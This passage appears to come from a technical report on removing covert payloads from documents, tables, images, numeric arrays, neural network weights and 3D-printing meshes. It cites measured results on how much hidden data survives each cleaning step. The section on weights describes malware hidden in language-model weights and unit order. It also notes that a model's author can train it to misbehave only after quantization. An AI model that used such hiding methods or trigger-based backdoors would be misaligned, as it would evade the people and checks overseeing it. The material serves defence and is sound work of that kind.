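Adhatarao and Lauradoux counted the 9,509 files at levels 2 and 3 as sanitized. They reported recovering sensitive information from the level 2 files, which make up 65 percent of that total. They recovered the metadata from all 1,237 level 2 files that someone had cleaned with ExifTool. The other 4,959 had never contained ordinary metadata, but other objects in them revealed details such as the authoring software.

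Only seven agencies sanitized most of their PDFs, and three of those reached level 3 for most files. The 65 percent figure covers sanitized files from all the agencies, not only those seven. The NSA did poorly by its own standard, since none of the 82 PDFs from its website reached level 3.

Even level 3 is weak evidence against a covert payload. Adhatarao and Lauradoux looked for readable text and known kinds of metadata, so a file could pass their check and still hold an encrypted message in the order of its objects.

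The closest newer measurement covers scientists' source files rather than agencies' PDFs. Pennekamp and colleagues examined all 2.7 million papers that the preprint server arXiv had published with source files by the end of 2025. They counted only material that appeared in at most two papers, to exclude template text. Comments of this kind appeared in 75 percent of papers, metadata in 56 percent and unused files in 25 percent, and 88 percent had at least one of the three. Among the papers they could compile, material the finished document didn't need took up 23 percent of the storage.

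The two studies measure different populations, so the 88 percent figure doesn't mean that cleaning has got worse since 2021. Both mostly count information left in by accident, but an insider can deliberately hide data in the same places. The newer study gives little reason to rely on authors to clean those places. Hidden information in arXiv sources has become more common since 2017, and neither new cleaning tools nor bad publicity had a noticeable effect.

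### Canonical JSON and Canonical XML

Programs often exchange data tables as JSON or XML, two text formats that label each value. Both have a published canonical form. RFC 8785, an internet specification from 2020, defines one for JSON. The World Wide Web Consortium published Canonical XML in 2001 and version 1.1 in 2008. These forms are meant to keep digital signatures valid when a file is reformatted without changing its data, since two programs with the same data can produce the same bytes to sign.

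Under RFC 8785, the record `{"length": 1.270e1, "id": "B-17"}` becomes `{"id":"B-17","length":12.7}`. The two standards treat the main free choices as follows.

| Free choice | RFC 8785 for JSON | Canonical XML 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of named fields | Sorts them | Sorts attributes, but not elements |
| Order of items in a list | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Spaces between items | Removes them | Keeps them between elements, tidies them inside tags |
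| Spelling of numbers | Uses one spelling | Leaves it alone |
| Alternative codes for special characters | Uses one spelling | Uses one spelling |
| Contents of text | Leaves them alone | Mostly leaves them alone |
| Comments | JSON has none | Keeps or removes them, depending on the variant |

JSON lists (arrays) keep their order because a list may hold steps or coordinates, and the standard provides no way to identify lists whose order is irrelevant. Text keeps its exact characters, so é can still be encoded in two ways, and a number in quotation marks, such as "12.70", keeps its final zero.

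RFC 8785 can also change data. It treats every number as a 64-bit double-precision value, a format that can't represent all large whole numbers. A serial number of 9007199254740993, for example, becomes 9007199254740992. RFC 8785 recommends storing such numbers as text, which preserves the digits but exempts them from the rule that each number be written in one standard way.

Canonical XML leaves more room for hidden data because it keeps the spaces and line breaks between elements as content, and there can be any number of them. Neither standard limits which fields a file may contain or how long a piece of text may be, so neither caps the residual capacity. The strict model must first set that cap by fixing the permitted fields, lengths and values. The canonical form then removes the remaining choices in how the same data can be written.

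### The order of a million rows

In many tables, row order offers the most room for a hidden payload. The order of a million different rows can encode log₂(1,000,000!) bits, which is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. If the order has no meaning, sorting the rows by a unique key removes any payload hidden in it.

The sort key has to be unique to each distinct row. Suppose a table covers 1,000 dates with 1,000 rows each, and the normalizer sorts by date but leaves rows with the same date in the order in which they arrived. The row order within each date can still carry about 8,500 bits, so the whole table can carry 8.5 million, or 46 percent of the original capacity. To remove this remaining capacity, the normalizer has to break ties using the other columns until only identical rows are tied.

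The sort key must not be something the file's writer can choose freely either. If the writer invented the row numbers, sorting by them produces an order the writer chose. The normalizer should sort by the rows' real content, renumber the rows, and update any references to them in other tables.

Sorting loses information when the original order has meaning. In a temperature log without timestamps, the order of the rows is the only record of when each reading was taken. Sorting the readings from lowest to highest would make a part that heated up and then cooled down appear to have only heated up. Removing timestamps as metadata would ruin a vibration measurement, because an engineer needs the intervals between readings to calculate a frequency.

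Stripping metadata can also easily remove units and provenance (the record of where data came from). If only a comment at the top of a table gives the unit as inches, a program that drops the comment and assumes millimetres will make every part 25.4 times too small. If a normalizer deletes the column that names the instrument, nobody can identify which readings came from a gauge later found to be faulty.

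The table's owner has to declare which columns and orders matter before anyone runs the normalizer. The normalizer must keep a declared order because it is part of the content. Someone tampering with the table can't rearrange a real sequence without falsifying the data, but an author who invents the readings can also choose their order.

### Pictures and drawings inside documents

Images are harder to clean because their visible content has so much room for small changes. Whitehead, in *Towards Eliminating Steganographic Communication*, collected the parts of an image where programs commonly hide data, scrambled them with random encryption keys and put them back. The second of three strength settings destroyed the messages from all 26 hiding programs tested, without visibly changing the images. Most watermarks survived the weakest setting, but stronger settings removed more of them.

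Belkind, Dubin and Dvir (2023), in *Open Image Content Disarm And Reconstruction*, combined rebuilding the image file with altering its pixels. Their system copies the colour values of a JPEG into a new file, shrinks the image to 97 percent and restores its size, blurs and sharpens it, and converts it to PNG and back. They first tried it on 1,805 malicious images. It rejected 213 as corrupt, and VirusTotal's malware scanners found nothing in the other 1,592 after the rewrite. The rebuild removed the malware, since the malware was outside the pixels and resizing alone removed none of it. They then used three different programs to hide messages in about 3,300 harmless photographs.

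Some newer methods hide the message while an AI model generates the image, so no clean original exists. In *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (2025), Frants and Agaian tested a defence against Pulsar, one of these methods. Their defence uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The defence adds slight noise to the image, shifts the result in the direction that most disturbs the model's reconstruction, and then removes the noise.

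The table shows the share of hidden messages that each conversion made unreadable, along with two measures of image quality. PSNR, in decibels, measures how close the new pixels are to the old ones, and a drop of 10 means the mean squared error is ten times larger. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and a score of 1 means the two images are identical.

| Test | Conversion | Messages destroyed | PSNR | SSIM |
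|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belkind and colleagues | Resize to 97% and back | 100% | 41.2 | 0.995 |
| | Blur, then sharpen | 100% | 37.0 | 0.975 |
| | JPEG to PNG to JPEG | 100% | 37.6 | 0.969 |
| | All three | 100% | 32.9 | 0.963 |
| Frants and Agaian | JPEG at quality 90 | 89% | 43.4 | 0.989 |
| | JPEG at quality 70 | 100% | 37.5 | 0.967 |
| | Resize to 88% and back | 59% | 36.3 | 0.964 |
| | Strong blur | 100% | 30.4 | 0.870 |
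| | Diffusion step without the shift | 8% | 50.5 | 0.997 |
| | Diffusion with a simple shift | 100% | 43.8 | 0.988 |
| | Diffusion with a colour-aware shift | 98% | 46.3 | 0.994 |

Resizing destroyed every message in the first test but only 59 percent in the second, even though the second test used a stronger resize. A result of 100 percent therefore applies only to the hiding programs tested. Belkind and colleagues kept all three steps for this reason, although doing so lowers image quality. Their full system typically changes a pixel by about 6 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, while the colour-aware diffusion method changes it by about 1.

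The diffusion result is based on only 64 small images and one hiding method. The defence also used the same pretrained model that had generated the images, an advantage that a real gateway would rarely have. Frants and Agaian passed the image data directly to the decoder instead of saving it in an ordinary image file, so the test did not include the rounding that saving can introduce.

The hidden channel was also unreliable to begin with, since the decoder got 29 percent of the bits wrong even in untouched images. The test counted a message as readable at error rates of up to 48 percent. After the colour-aware method the error rate was 48.6 percent, slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. If the errors were independent, each image's 65,536 hidden bits could still carry about 39 bits of information, so about seven images could carry a 256-bit key. JPEG at quality 70 would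 reduce this to about 10 bits per image. It took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 83 for the diffusion method.

Neither test used engineering drawings, for which these quality scores can be badly misleading. On a white page of a million pixels, erasing a black decimal point of four pixels gives a PSNR of 54, better than any score in the table. The page looks almost the same, but a dimension of 12.5 has become 125. A vector drawing, which stores lines as coordinates, should be rebuilt with its text kept as text. If the drawing exists only as an image, someone should compare the dimensions marked on it before and after the conversion.

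### Flattening pages to pixels

The most drastic way to clean a document is to turn each page into a picture and build a new file from the pictures. This removes metadata, scripts, attachments, unreferenced objects, text behind images and character shifts too small to affect any pixel. The operator doesn't need to know where data can be hidden in the format, because none of the old file's structure survives.

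The losses are long:

- Readers can't search, select or copy the text, and screen readers have nothing to read.
- Links, bookmarks, forms and layers stop working.
- Lines lose their exact coordinates, so nobody can zoom in without limit or take precise measurements from a drawing.
- Embedded 3D models become still images, and spreadsheets lose their formulas.
- Signatures no longer match, and files usually grow.

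Flattening a page to an image still keeps anything that affects its pixels. An A4 page at 300 pixels per inch has about 8.7 million pixels. If each pixel can take either of two shades that look the same, the page can hold 8.7 million hidden bits, or about 1.1 megabytes. Reducing every pixel to pure black or white removes faint shades, but it also removes photographs and colour coding. It leaves the wording, line breaks and drawing unchanged, so these can still carry hidden data.

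An operator can make the document searchable again by running optical character recognition (OCR) on the new page images, so that the text layer comes from the visible page and not from the sender. OCR mistakes are dangerous in a table of dimensions, because someone who copies a number into a spreadsheet may get a different value from the correct one shown on the page.

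## Rounding numerical constants, tolerances and arrays

Writing numbers in a standard format preserves every digit, including digits far finer than the machine that makes the part can reproduce. Rounding removes these surplus digits, but someone must first decide which digits are surplus.

### One coordinate in 32 bits

Binary STL files, many simulation results and many neural networks store numbers in the 32-bit floating-point format, which is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, and eight hold the exponent, which sets a power of two. The other 23 bits, the mantissa, hold the fractional digits of a number between 1 and 2, which is multiplied by that power of two.

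The coordinate 41.3725 mm, for example, is 1.292890625 × 2⁵. Every value from 32 up to 64 mm has the same exponent, so the 23 mantissa bits divide that range into 2²³ (about 8.4 million) equal steps of 2⁻¹⁸ mm, or about 3.8 nanometres. Since 41.3725 lies between two representable values, the file stores the nearer one, about 41.3725014.

Rounding to the nearest 0.01 mm turns this coordinate into 41.37. It does the same to all of the roughly 2,621 representable values between 41.365 and 41.375, so it removes log₂ 2,621, or about 11.4 bits. The number of bits removed depends on the size of the coordinate, because the gap between representable values doubles at each power of two. The same rounding removes 16.4 bits from a coordinate between 1 and 2 mm, and only 7.4 bits from one between 512 and 1,024 mm.

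Zero and "not a number" (NaN) need separate treatment because each has more than one code. Zero has a positive and a negative code. NaN, which often marks a missing reading, has about 16.8 million codes, and most programs treat them all alike. Rounding usually returns a NaN unchanged, so each missing reading could carry almost 24 bits of hidden data. The normalizer can write one code for zero and one for NaN. This usually loses nothing, but the statistics language R uses a particular NaN code to distinguish missing values from failed calculations.

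### Matching the step to the tolerance

Suppose the design permits this coordinate to deviate by ±0.05 mm. About 26,200 floating-point values lie within that range, so a tamperer could hide 14.7 bits in the choice among them. After rounding to 0.01 mm, about ten acceptable values remain, enough to hide 3.3 bits. A file with 10,000 such coordinates could still carry about 33,000 bits, or four kilobytes.

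A coarser step leaves fewer bits but moves the coordinate further.

| Rounding step | Largest shift | Share of the ±0.05 mm used up | Acceptable values left | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 mm | 0.0005 mm | 1% | about 100 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 mm | 0.005 mm | 10% | about 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 mm | 0.025 mm | 50% | about 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 mm | 0.05 mm | 100% | 1 or 2 | 0 to 1 |

The manufacturer needs most of the tolerance for its own errors, so a normalizer can't use all of it. With a step of 0.1 mm, the nominal 41.37 becomes 41.4, which uses 0.03 of the 0.05 mm before manufacturing starts. The rounding also leaves room for one hidden bit, because acceptable values below 41.35 become 41.3 while the rest become 41.4. A designer who had specified 41.4 would avoid both problems, because the nominal value would not move and every acceptable value would round to it.

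The rounding step has to match the tolerance of each dimension, because a single step for the whole file works badly when tolerances differ. Rounding to 0.01 mm could use up the entire tolerance of a bearing seat that permits ±0.005 mm, but it would leave about 100 acceptable values for a cover edge that permits ±0.5 mm, enough to encode about 6.6 bits.

### The digits above the step

Rounding destroys data hidden in the digits it discards, but a hider can also use the digits that survive. *Quantization Index Modulation* (Chen and Wornell, 2001) explains how hidden data can withstand such changes, in a study of watermarks that have to survive processing and deliberate attack. In its method, each possible message has its own set of permitted values, and the sets lie a minimum distance apart. A change smaller than half that distance can't turn one message into another. A larger distance protects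 against larger changes but requires the hider to disturb the original more.

Chen and Wornell proved that this gives a better trade-off than writing into the lowest bits or adding a faint noise pattern. Their guarantee covers every change below the limit, even by an attacker who knows the method. Rounding to 0.01 mm is such a limited change, since it moves no value by more than 0.005 mm and leaves values already on the grid unchanged. Keeping the grid secret would help the defender little, because it wouldn't make the shift any larger.

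The tolerance limits a tamperer, who has no choice of value if the design accepts only one grid point. But it hardly limits an author who knows the grid and can set the nominal dimension to any grid point at which the part would work. This agrees with the Gaussian capacity formula, in which capacity stays above zero under any distortion that keeps the data useful. It also means that hiding data in the lowest bits is an easy test for any rounding normalizer.

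### Tolerances and standard values

A stated tolerance is also a number in the file, so it can carry a payload. If any total width from 0.0800 to 0.1200 mm is acceptable and the file records four decimals, the writer can choose among 401 values, enough to encode 8.6 bits. ISO 286, the international system of limits and fits, groups tolerances into grades. For dimensions between 30 and 50 mm, three neighbouring grades have widths of 0.062, 0.100 and 0.160 mm. Only 0.100 mm is in the acceptable range, so restricting the file to standard grades leaves one choice and removes all 8.6 bits.

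Rounding to a series of preferred numbers does the same for other constants. Suppose a circuit would work with any resistor from 9,000 to 11,000 ohms. A choice among the 2,001 whole-ohm values in that range can carry 11 bits. The common series with 24 values per factor of ten has three values in the range (9,100, 10,000 and 11,000), which leaves 1.6 bits. The finer series with 96 values per factor of ten has nine, which leaves 3.2 bits. Parts in standard values are also cheaper and easier to buy, so here the rewrite may improve the design.

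Rounding a tolerance to the wrong standard grade can be expensive. If a machine's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, a tolerance of ±0.05 mm rejects 1.2 percent of parts. The next tighter grade, ±0.031 mm, rejects 12 percent, and the workshop may have to cut more slowly or add a grinding step. The next looser grade, ±0.08 mm, rejects almost none, so parts that inspection would have caught reach assembly, where some won't fit. A normalizer should therefore reject a non-standard tolerance and leave the choice of grade to an engineer.

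The normalizer also shouldn't take its rounding step from a tolerance that an untrusted party wrote. If the file states ±0.0005 mm where ±0.05 mm would do, a program that trusts it will keep two more decimal digits, which can hide 6.6 more bits in each dimension.

### How many digits carry real information

Drawings give tolerances for dimensions, but measured and simulated arrays rarely come with any. *Compressing atmospheric data into its real information content* (Klöwer, Razinger and colleagues, 2022) estimates the useful precision from the data itself. The method pairs each bit of a number with the bit in the same position at the neighbouring grid point and calculates their mutual information, which is how much one bit reveals about the other.

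The mutual information between neighbouring bits is 1 bit if 0 and 1 are equally common and the neighbours always match, and zero if the neighbours are unrelated. Klöwer, Fatihi and colleagues (2023), in *What is the real information in weather and climate data?*, give an example where both bits are 0 in 60 percent of pairs, both are 1 in 20 percent and they differ in the rest, so the mutual information is about 0.2 bits. The real information in a number is the sum of the mutual information over all bit positions. They suggest keeping enough leading bits to preserve 99 percent of that information and rounding the remaining bits to zero.

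Klöwer and colleagues found that most variables in data from Europe's Copernicus atmospheric monitoring service had fewer than 7 bits of real information per value. Rounding the values to keep 99 percent of that information, then compressing them losslessly, made the data 17 times smaller than in 64-bit form. Adding the compressor ZFP made the data more than 60 times smaller, with no significant increase in forecast error.

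The method was designed to save storage, but it also suits a normalizer well. Encrypted data looks like a series of unrelated bits, so it blends in best where neighbouring bits are already unrelated, and the rounding clears those positions. If each value in an array of a million 32-bit values keeps 7 of its 23 mantissa bits, the array loses 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes, of hiding space.

Keeping 7 mantissa bits leaves a relative error of at most 0.4 percent in each value. That error may be harmless for a gas concentration, but that precision would be useless for the bracket, because its 41.3725 mm coordinate would be rounded to a multiple of 0.25 mm. The climate data have a milder version of this problem, since the errors in sea surface temperature are larger in the tropics.

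Klöwer and colleagues list other weak points. A rainfall map can be smooth in one region and rough in another, so they recommend analysing the regions separately. Rounding also flattens gradients too small to count as significant. Engineering tables pose a more basic problem, because the method relies on neighbouring values being similar. In a list of unrelated dimensions they aren't, and the method would treat digits that matter as insignificant. The operator should also set the precision in advance from trusted data of the same kind, since an untrusted writer could influence a precision calculated from the suspect file.

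### Compressors with a guaranteed error

Error-bounded compressors let the user set the largest permitted error. In the usual mode, *TOPIQ* (2026) explains, the user chooses an absolute or relative limit and the compressor guarantees that every reconstructed value stays within it. The best-known family, SZ, works in three steps, which Cappello, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Lossy Compression of Scientific Data*, describe:

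1. It predicts each value from values that it has already compressed and reconstructed.
2. It assigns the difference between the prediction and the true value to a numbered bin. If the bins are twice as wide as the permitted error, the middle of a bin is always close enough.
3. It compresses the bin numbers without loss.

ZFP instead divides the array into small blocks, gives the numbers in each block a common exponent and applies a transform that removes much of the repetition between them. It is designed mainly for a fixed size or precision rather than a strict limit on the error in each value, according to *Neural Residual Modeling for Scientific Data Compression under Guaranteed Error Bounds* (2026).

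The guarantee limits damage to the data, but a normalizer must also destroy hidden messages, and the guarantee sets no minimum for that. *ClimateBenchPress (v1.0)* (Reichelt, Tyree and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of twelve compressor variants on climate data. For air pressure, SZ3's errors were spread fairly evenly over the permitted range, while ZFP's clustered near zero, so ZFP probably leaves more of a payload intact at the same setting.

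The guarantee can also fail. SZ3 and ZFP exceeded some relative limits, partly because SZ3 measures relative error against the range of the whole array rather than against each value. Both also replaced some missing values with numbers without warning, which could make a failed sensor in a test log appear to have given a plausible reading. Rounding the mantissa and then compressing without loss was more dependable, but the compression ratio was only about 10. This method still exceeded its limit on some rainfall values, though those were too small to be physically plausible.

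*PointZip* (Li, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer compressor that gives each value its own error limit. The limit equals the uncertainty of the data at that point, taken from the spread among ten alternative reconstructions of the same weather. PointZip first compresses the array as an image, then corrects only the points whose error exceeds their limit. It rounds each correction to a step of at most twice that limit, so the step matches the tolerance, as it had to for the bearing seat and the cover.

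PointZip compressed the most used variables of ERA5, a global record of past weather, by a factor of 69. Forty years of these variables would shrink from 275 terabytes to 4, and errors in neural weather forecasts rose by less than 1 percent.

These ratios also limit how much data can be hidden in a file, because the weather data and any payload must together fit in an average of 0.46 bits per value, down from 32. An operator can therefore cap the remaining capacity by rejecting arrays whose compressed size exceeds a set limit.

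*TOPIQ* points out that a small error in every value doesn't guarantee a small error in results calculated from those values. Cappello and colleagues report that climate centres often publish data without knowing how others will analyse it, which makes them cautious about lossy compression. A company that sends test data to a supplier usually knows what the data is for and can check the results that matter.

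### Hidden data in neural network weights

The best measurements of rounding as a defence come from neural networks, because their weight files contain millions of numbers and loss of function can be measured as a drop in accuracy. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) reports overwriting from 1 to all 32 bits of each weight, starting with the least significant. Models with 32-bit weights were not significantly more accurate than those with 16-bit weights, and for some models 8 bits were more than enough.

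In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) wrote two pieces of malware into the low bits of the weights of four language and image models. Using up to 16 of the 23 mantissa bits hardly affected accuracy. From 19 bits on, the larger piece caused measurable losses, at worst 0.78 percent. But at 19 bits per weight, its 9 megabytes fit into about 4 million of each model's 86 to 125 million weights. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how overwriting the low bits of every weight would affect accuracy.

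They then compared seven ways to remove the malware from the lowest 19 bits. The table gives the share of payload bits that still read correctly after each one. Guessing would get 50 percent right. The third column estimates how much information a million of those bits could still carry if the errors were independent.

| Treatment | Payload bits read correctly | Bits left per million | Accuracy lost (points) |
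|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite with a varying pattern (GrayShield) | 50.3% | 0 | −0.10 |
| Overwrite with one fixed pattern | 50.0% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Quantize to 8 bits and convert back | 50.1% | about 0 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tune on 256 clean examples | 54.7% | 6,300 | 0.38 |
| Add random noise | 68.5% | 101,000 | −0.02 |
| Change selected weights | 90.0% | 531,000 | 0.05 |
| Flip random bits | 97.3% | 821,000 | 0.01 |

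Fine-tuning (training the model a little further) can still leave room for a payload, even though its result in the second column is almost as good as that of overwriting. At 6,300 bits per million, the space that held the larger piece of malware could still carry about 56 kilobytes, more than the archive in the statue. Noise was also unreliable, because its results varied widely between runs. The accuracy figures do little to distinguish the treatments, since one answer in the 512-example test changes the score by 0.2 points.

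The zeros for overwriting follow from a short proof. If the new bits don't depend on the payload, they can't contain any information about it. Foundjem and colleagues note that this doesn't require a secret key or their special pattern, so setting the bits to zero would work too. The proof doesn't cover the 13 of 32 bits in each weight that are left unchanged.

Quantization also replaces every low bit, but an 8-bit weight can still take up to 256 values, so data hidden in the choice of value can survive. In *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026), hidden medical images remained recognisable after fine-tuning, pruning (the removal of less important weights) and even 4-bit quantization. The near-perfect results in the table therefore apply only to data hidden in low bits. Quantization also creates a risk, because a model's author can train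 it to misbehave only after someone quantizes it.

### Rounding leaves the order untouched

Rounding, however coarse, changes values but not their positions. Many units inside a neural network can be reordered without changing the function it computes, as long as their incoming and outgoing connections are rearranged to match. Wood and Stringer (2026) calculate in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* that the order of 4,096 units can carry 43,250 bits, or 5.4 kilobytes. Mistral 7B, a mid-sized language model, has many such groups, and together their orders can carry 714 kilobytes.

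Reordering the units at random removes this payload. It also disrupts data hidden in the weights' digits, because the recipient no longer knows where to look. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) and *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) proposed defences of this kind. When Wood and Stringer tested NeuPerm on a small language model, it never removed a payload from the table of word representations, because it doesn't reorder that part. In the attention layers, it removed 77 percent of payloads that used error correction. Each of those layers has only four blocks to shuffle, and a random shuffle often leaves some in place.

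Wood and Stringer reorder every part of the network, using only shuffles that move every unit to a new position. Their method removed every payload in the same tests, and also one that filled all 714 kilobytes available in Mistral 7B. Excluding some shuffles leaks a little information, because the recipient can infer that the original order wasn't the one that arrived. For large groups the leak is about 1.4 bits per shuffle, whereas a uniformly random shuffle or a sort would leak none.

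Reordering is lossless in exact arithmetic, but computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. With reordering, the small model's most likely next word or word fragment stayed the same at about 98.7 percent of positions. The disturbance was larger in all three quantized versions, two at 8 bits and one at 6.

A normalizer that both rounds and sorts should round first. Suppose two rows of a parts table have lengths of 12.7001 and 12.7002 mm. If the program sorts them by length and then rounds both to 12.70, the row order still reflects the digits that rounding removed. If it rounds first, the lengths tie and the other columns decide the order.

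### When rounding breaks the data

Rounding numbers separately can break the relations between them. A 100 mm plate might have three sections of 33.334, 33.333 and 33.333 mm. If each length is rounded to the nearest 0.01 mm, all three become 33.33 mm and the total drops to 99.99 mm. Rounding the boundary positions instead, measured from one end of the plate, gives 33.33, 66.67 and 100.00 mm. This keeps the total at 100 mm but lengthens the middle section by 0.007 mm.

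Rounding can also merge points. Two points 0.004 mm apart may land on the same grid point, which can collapse a triangle in a mesh. Rounding timestamps may make events in a test log simultaneous. In a pressure field, two separate peaks can become one while every value stays within its error bound. *TopoSZp* (2026) notes that existing error-bounded compressors don't preserve such topological features, and presents one designed to do so.

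Digital filters can fail after a much smaller change. A smoothing filter might calculate each output as the new input, plus 1.998 times the last output, minus 0.998001 times the one before. With a constant input of 1, the output settles at one million. Rounding both coefficients to three decimals changes only the second, to 0.998, a shift of one part in a million, but the output then grows without limit. A program that uses this filter to drive a motor would fail, even though the change would pass any reasonable limit on individual errors.

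Some simulations are just as sensitive, and engineers call them ill-conditioned. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. If rounding changes only 2.0001 to 2.000, the solution becomes x = 2, y = 0. If it also changes 1.0001 to 1.000, the two equations become identical and have infinitely many solutions.

An operator can catch many of these failures by calculating the result that matters, such as the total length or the filter's response, before and after rounding. If the result changes too much, the operator can keep more digits in the numbers responsible. Keeping three extra decimal digits per number makes room for at most 10 more hidden bits in one filter coefficient, but 10 million in a million-value array.

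## Cleaning triangle meshes and 3D printing files

A triangle mesh is mostly a list of coordinates, so rounding works on it much as it does on any array. But the arrangement of the list can also hide a lot of data, which a normalizer can erase without moving the surface.

### Free choices in an STL file

In the text version of STL, one triangle, or facet, looks like this:

```
facet normal 0 0 1
  outer loop
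    vertex 0 0 5
    vertex 20 0 5
    vertex 0 10 5
  endloop
endfacet
```

The three vertex lines give the x, y and z coordinates of the triangle's corners. The normal is an arrow that points out of the object, here straight up. By convention, the corners run counter-clockwise when viewed from outside the object.

Yampolskiy and colleagues identified several choices in a mesh file that need not affect the printed shape. The facets can come in any order. Each facet can start at any of its three corners, as long as the corners still run counter-clockwise. The normal is redundant because the corners determine it, and some slicers ignore it and calculate their own. The text version also allows 2e1 in place of 20, and extra spaces, tabs and comments.

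The archive in the statue was encoded only in each facet's starting corner, at one bit per facet. Yampolskiy and colleagues report 68,646 facets and a capacity of 46,080 bytes, but that many facets would hold only 8,580 bytes, too little for the 36,004-byte archive. A mesh of 368,646 facets would hold 46,080 whole bytes, so the reported count is probably missing its first digit.

A mesh of that size can hold far more data than the archive needed. The order of its facets can carry log₂(368,646!) bits, or about 6.3 million. The choice of starting corner can carry log₂ 3 bits per facet, or about 1.6, if the hider uses all three corners.

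| Free choice | Version of the format | Bits per facet | Room in 368,646 facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the facets | Both | 17 | 786 kB |
| Starting corner | Both | 1.6 | 73 kB |
| Normal vector, if the slicer ignores it | Binary | up to 96 | 4.4 MB |
| Attribute bytes | Binary | 16 | 737 kB |
| Plain or scientific notation for each coordinate | Text | 9 | 415 kB |
| Extra spaces at the ends of lines | Text | 7 | 323 kB |

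The binary version stores the same triangles in less space. It opens with an 80-byte header and a 4-byte count of the facets. Each facet then takes 50 bytes: 12 for the normal, 36 for the corners and 2 "attribute" bytes that are normally zero. The header has no effect on the shape and could hold two 256-bit encryption keys. A normalizer can fill the header and the attribute bytes with zeros and drop anything after the last counted facet. Some programs store colours in the header or attribute bytes, so a coloured model may lose its colours.

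### A sanitizer that moves nothing

Dolgavin and colleagues designed their STL cleaner, which they call a sanitizer, around six requirements:

1. It must not assume any particular code. They count at least 90 ways to read data from the starting corners alone.
2. It must clean every known hiding place, because the same data may be in several of them.
3. It must not assume which facets work together to encode a bit.
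4. It must not harm the print, so it may not move, add or delete corners or facets.
5. It must clean each hiding place completely, whether or not anyone suspects a payload.
6. Nobody may be able to recover the payload from the cleaned file, so the program's actions must not depend on the data it finds.

Sorting the facets would break the wording of the last requirement but meet its aim. The original order affects how the facets are moved, but not the order they end up in.

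The sanitizer instead works with random choices:

1. It loads the facets into memory.
2. It shuffles them. It swaps the last facet with one picked at random from the whole list, then does the same for the second-to-last facet and the ones before it, and so on to the start. A facet may also stay where it is.
3. It rotates the corners of each facet one place left, one place right or not at all, with equal probability.
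4. It recalculates each normal from the corners. This corrects reversed normals and also erases data in the length or exact direction of the arrow.
5. It saves the file with the same number notation and spacing throughout.

Dolgavin and colleagues tested the shuffle and the rotation separately on the Stanford bunny, a widely used 3D scan of a ceramic rabbit. They hid a random sequence of 1,024 bits in the file, cleaned it, and checked which bits had kept their values. They repeated this 100 times with the same sequence. On average, 50 percent of the bits were unchanged after the shuffle and 50 percent after the rotation. But after the rotation, bits with one value survived 33.3 percent of the time and bits with the other value 66.6 percent.

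The recipient learns nothing about the payload from the 66.6 percent survival rate of zeros. In this test, one of the three possible starting corners encoded a 1, and either of the other two encoded a 0. A random rotation makes each corner equally likely to come first, so the recipient reads a 1 a third of the time and a 0 two thirds of the time, whatever the sender wrote.

The 50 percent result for the shuffle also fits a complete loss of information, but an average can't prove it. A faulty cleaner that left half of all files alone and flipped every bit in the other half would also preserve each bit 50 percent of the time. The recipient would then only have to decide between two possible messages, so 1,023 of the 1,024 bits would get through.

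Dolgavin and colleagues say that they can't formally prove that no code survives their sanitizer. But the earlier argument that a fair shuffle leaves zero bits does prove that none survives in the facet order, the starting corners or any combination of the two. The normals and the formatting then follow from the rearranged triangles, so only the set of triangles can still carry a payload.

The argument holds only if the random numbers are unpredictable and the program copies nothing else from the old file, such as the object's name or the binary header.

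The test examined hidden bits but did not include printing. Yampolskiy and colleagues had printed a model whose facets had altered starting corners, but they left open whether reordering the facets could cause small numerical deviations in the printed shape. A company could check this by slicing a model before and after cleaning and comparing the outlines of each layer.

### What the triangles can still carry

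The sanitizer leaves the spare bits in the coordinates, and these alone can hold about as much data as the facet order did. A closed mesh has roughly half as many corner points as facets, so the statue has about 184,000 points and 553,000 coordinates. Suppose the file is binary, every coordinate is between 32 and 64 mm, and differences below 0.01 mm don't matter. Each coordinate then has 11.4 spare bits, as in the 41.3725 mm example. The total is about 6.3 million bits, or 785 kilobytes, enough for more than 20 copies of the archive.

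Flat faces can also carry hidden data, because there are several ways to divide them into triangles. A rectangle can be cut along either diagonal, which gives one bit. A flat convex face can be divided in 5 ways if it has five corners and 14 if it has six, and the number grows quickly with more corners. For the end of a cylinder drawn with 100 straight sides, the choice can carry about 185 bits. Both ends and the 100 rectangles around the side can together carry about 470 bits, so a plain cylinder with 396 facets has room for a 256-bit key.

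Whoever writes the file can also add unnecessary points inside a flat face, so there is no fixed limit on how much data the mesh can hide. On a curved surface, cutting along the other diagonal changes the shape slightly. A scanned statue therefore offers few choices that leave its shape unchanged, while a machined bracket may offer many.

A normalizer can erase this choice without changing the shape. It merges neighbouring facets in the same plane, deletes unneeded points and divides the resulting faces into triangles by a fixed rule. It has to treat both sides of a shared edge alike, or the faces will no longer meet point to point. This adds and deletes facets, so it conflicts with the fourth requirement of Dolgavin and colleagues.

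Their sanitizer also keeps the order in which each facet's corners are listed. If the order is clockwise, the facet is inside out, and the recalculated normal will point inwards. Dolgavin and colleagues exclude such files because they may not print. But if the recipient's software repairs inside-out facets, the choice of order can carry one bit per facet, or 46 kilobytes in the statue. A normalizer can find these facets by comparing neighbours, which in a correct mesh list the ends of their shared edge in opposite orders.

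### Rounding, remeshing and rebuilding the surface

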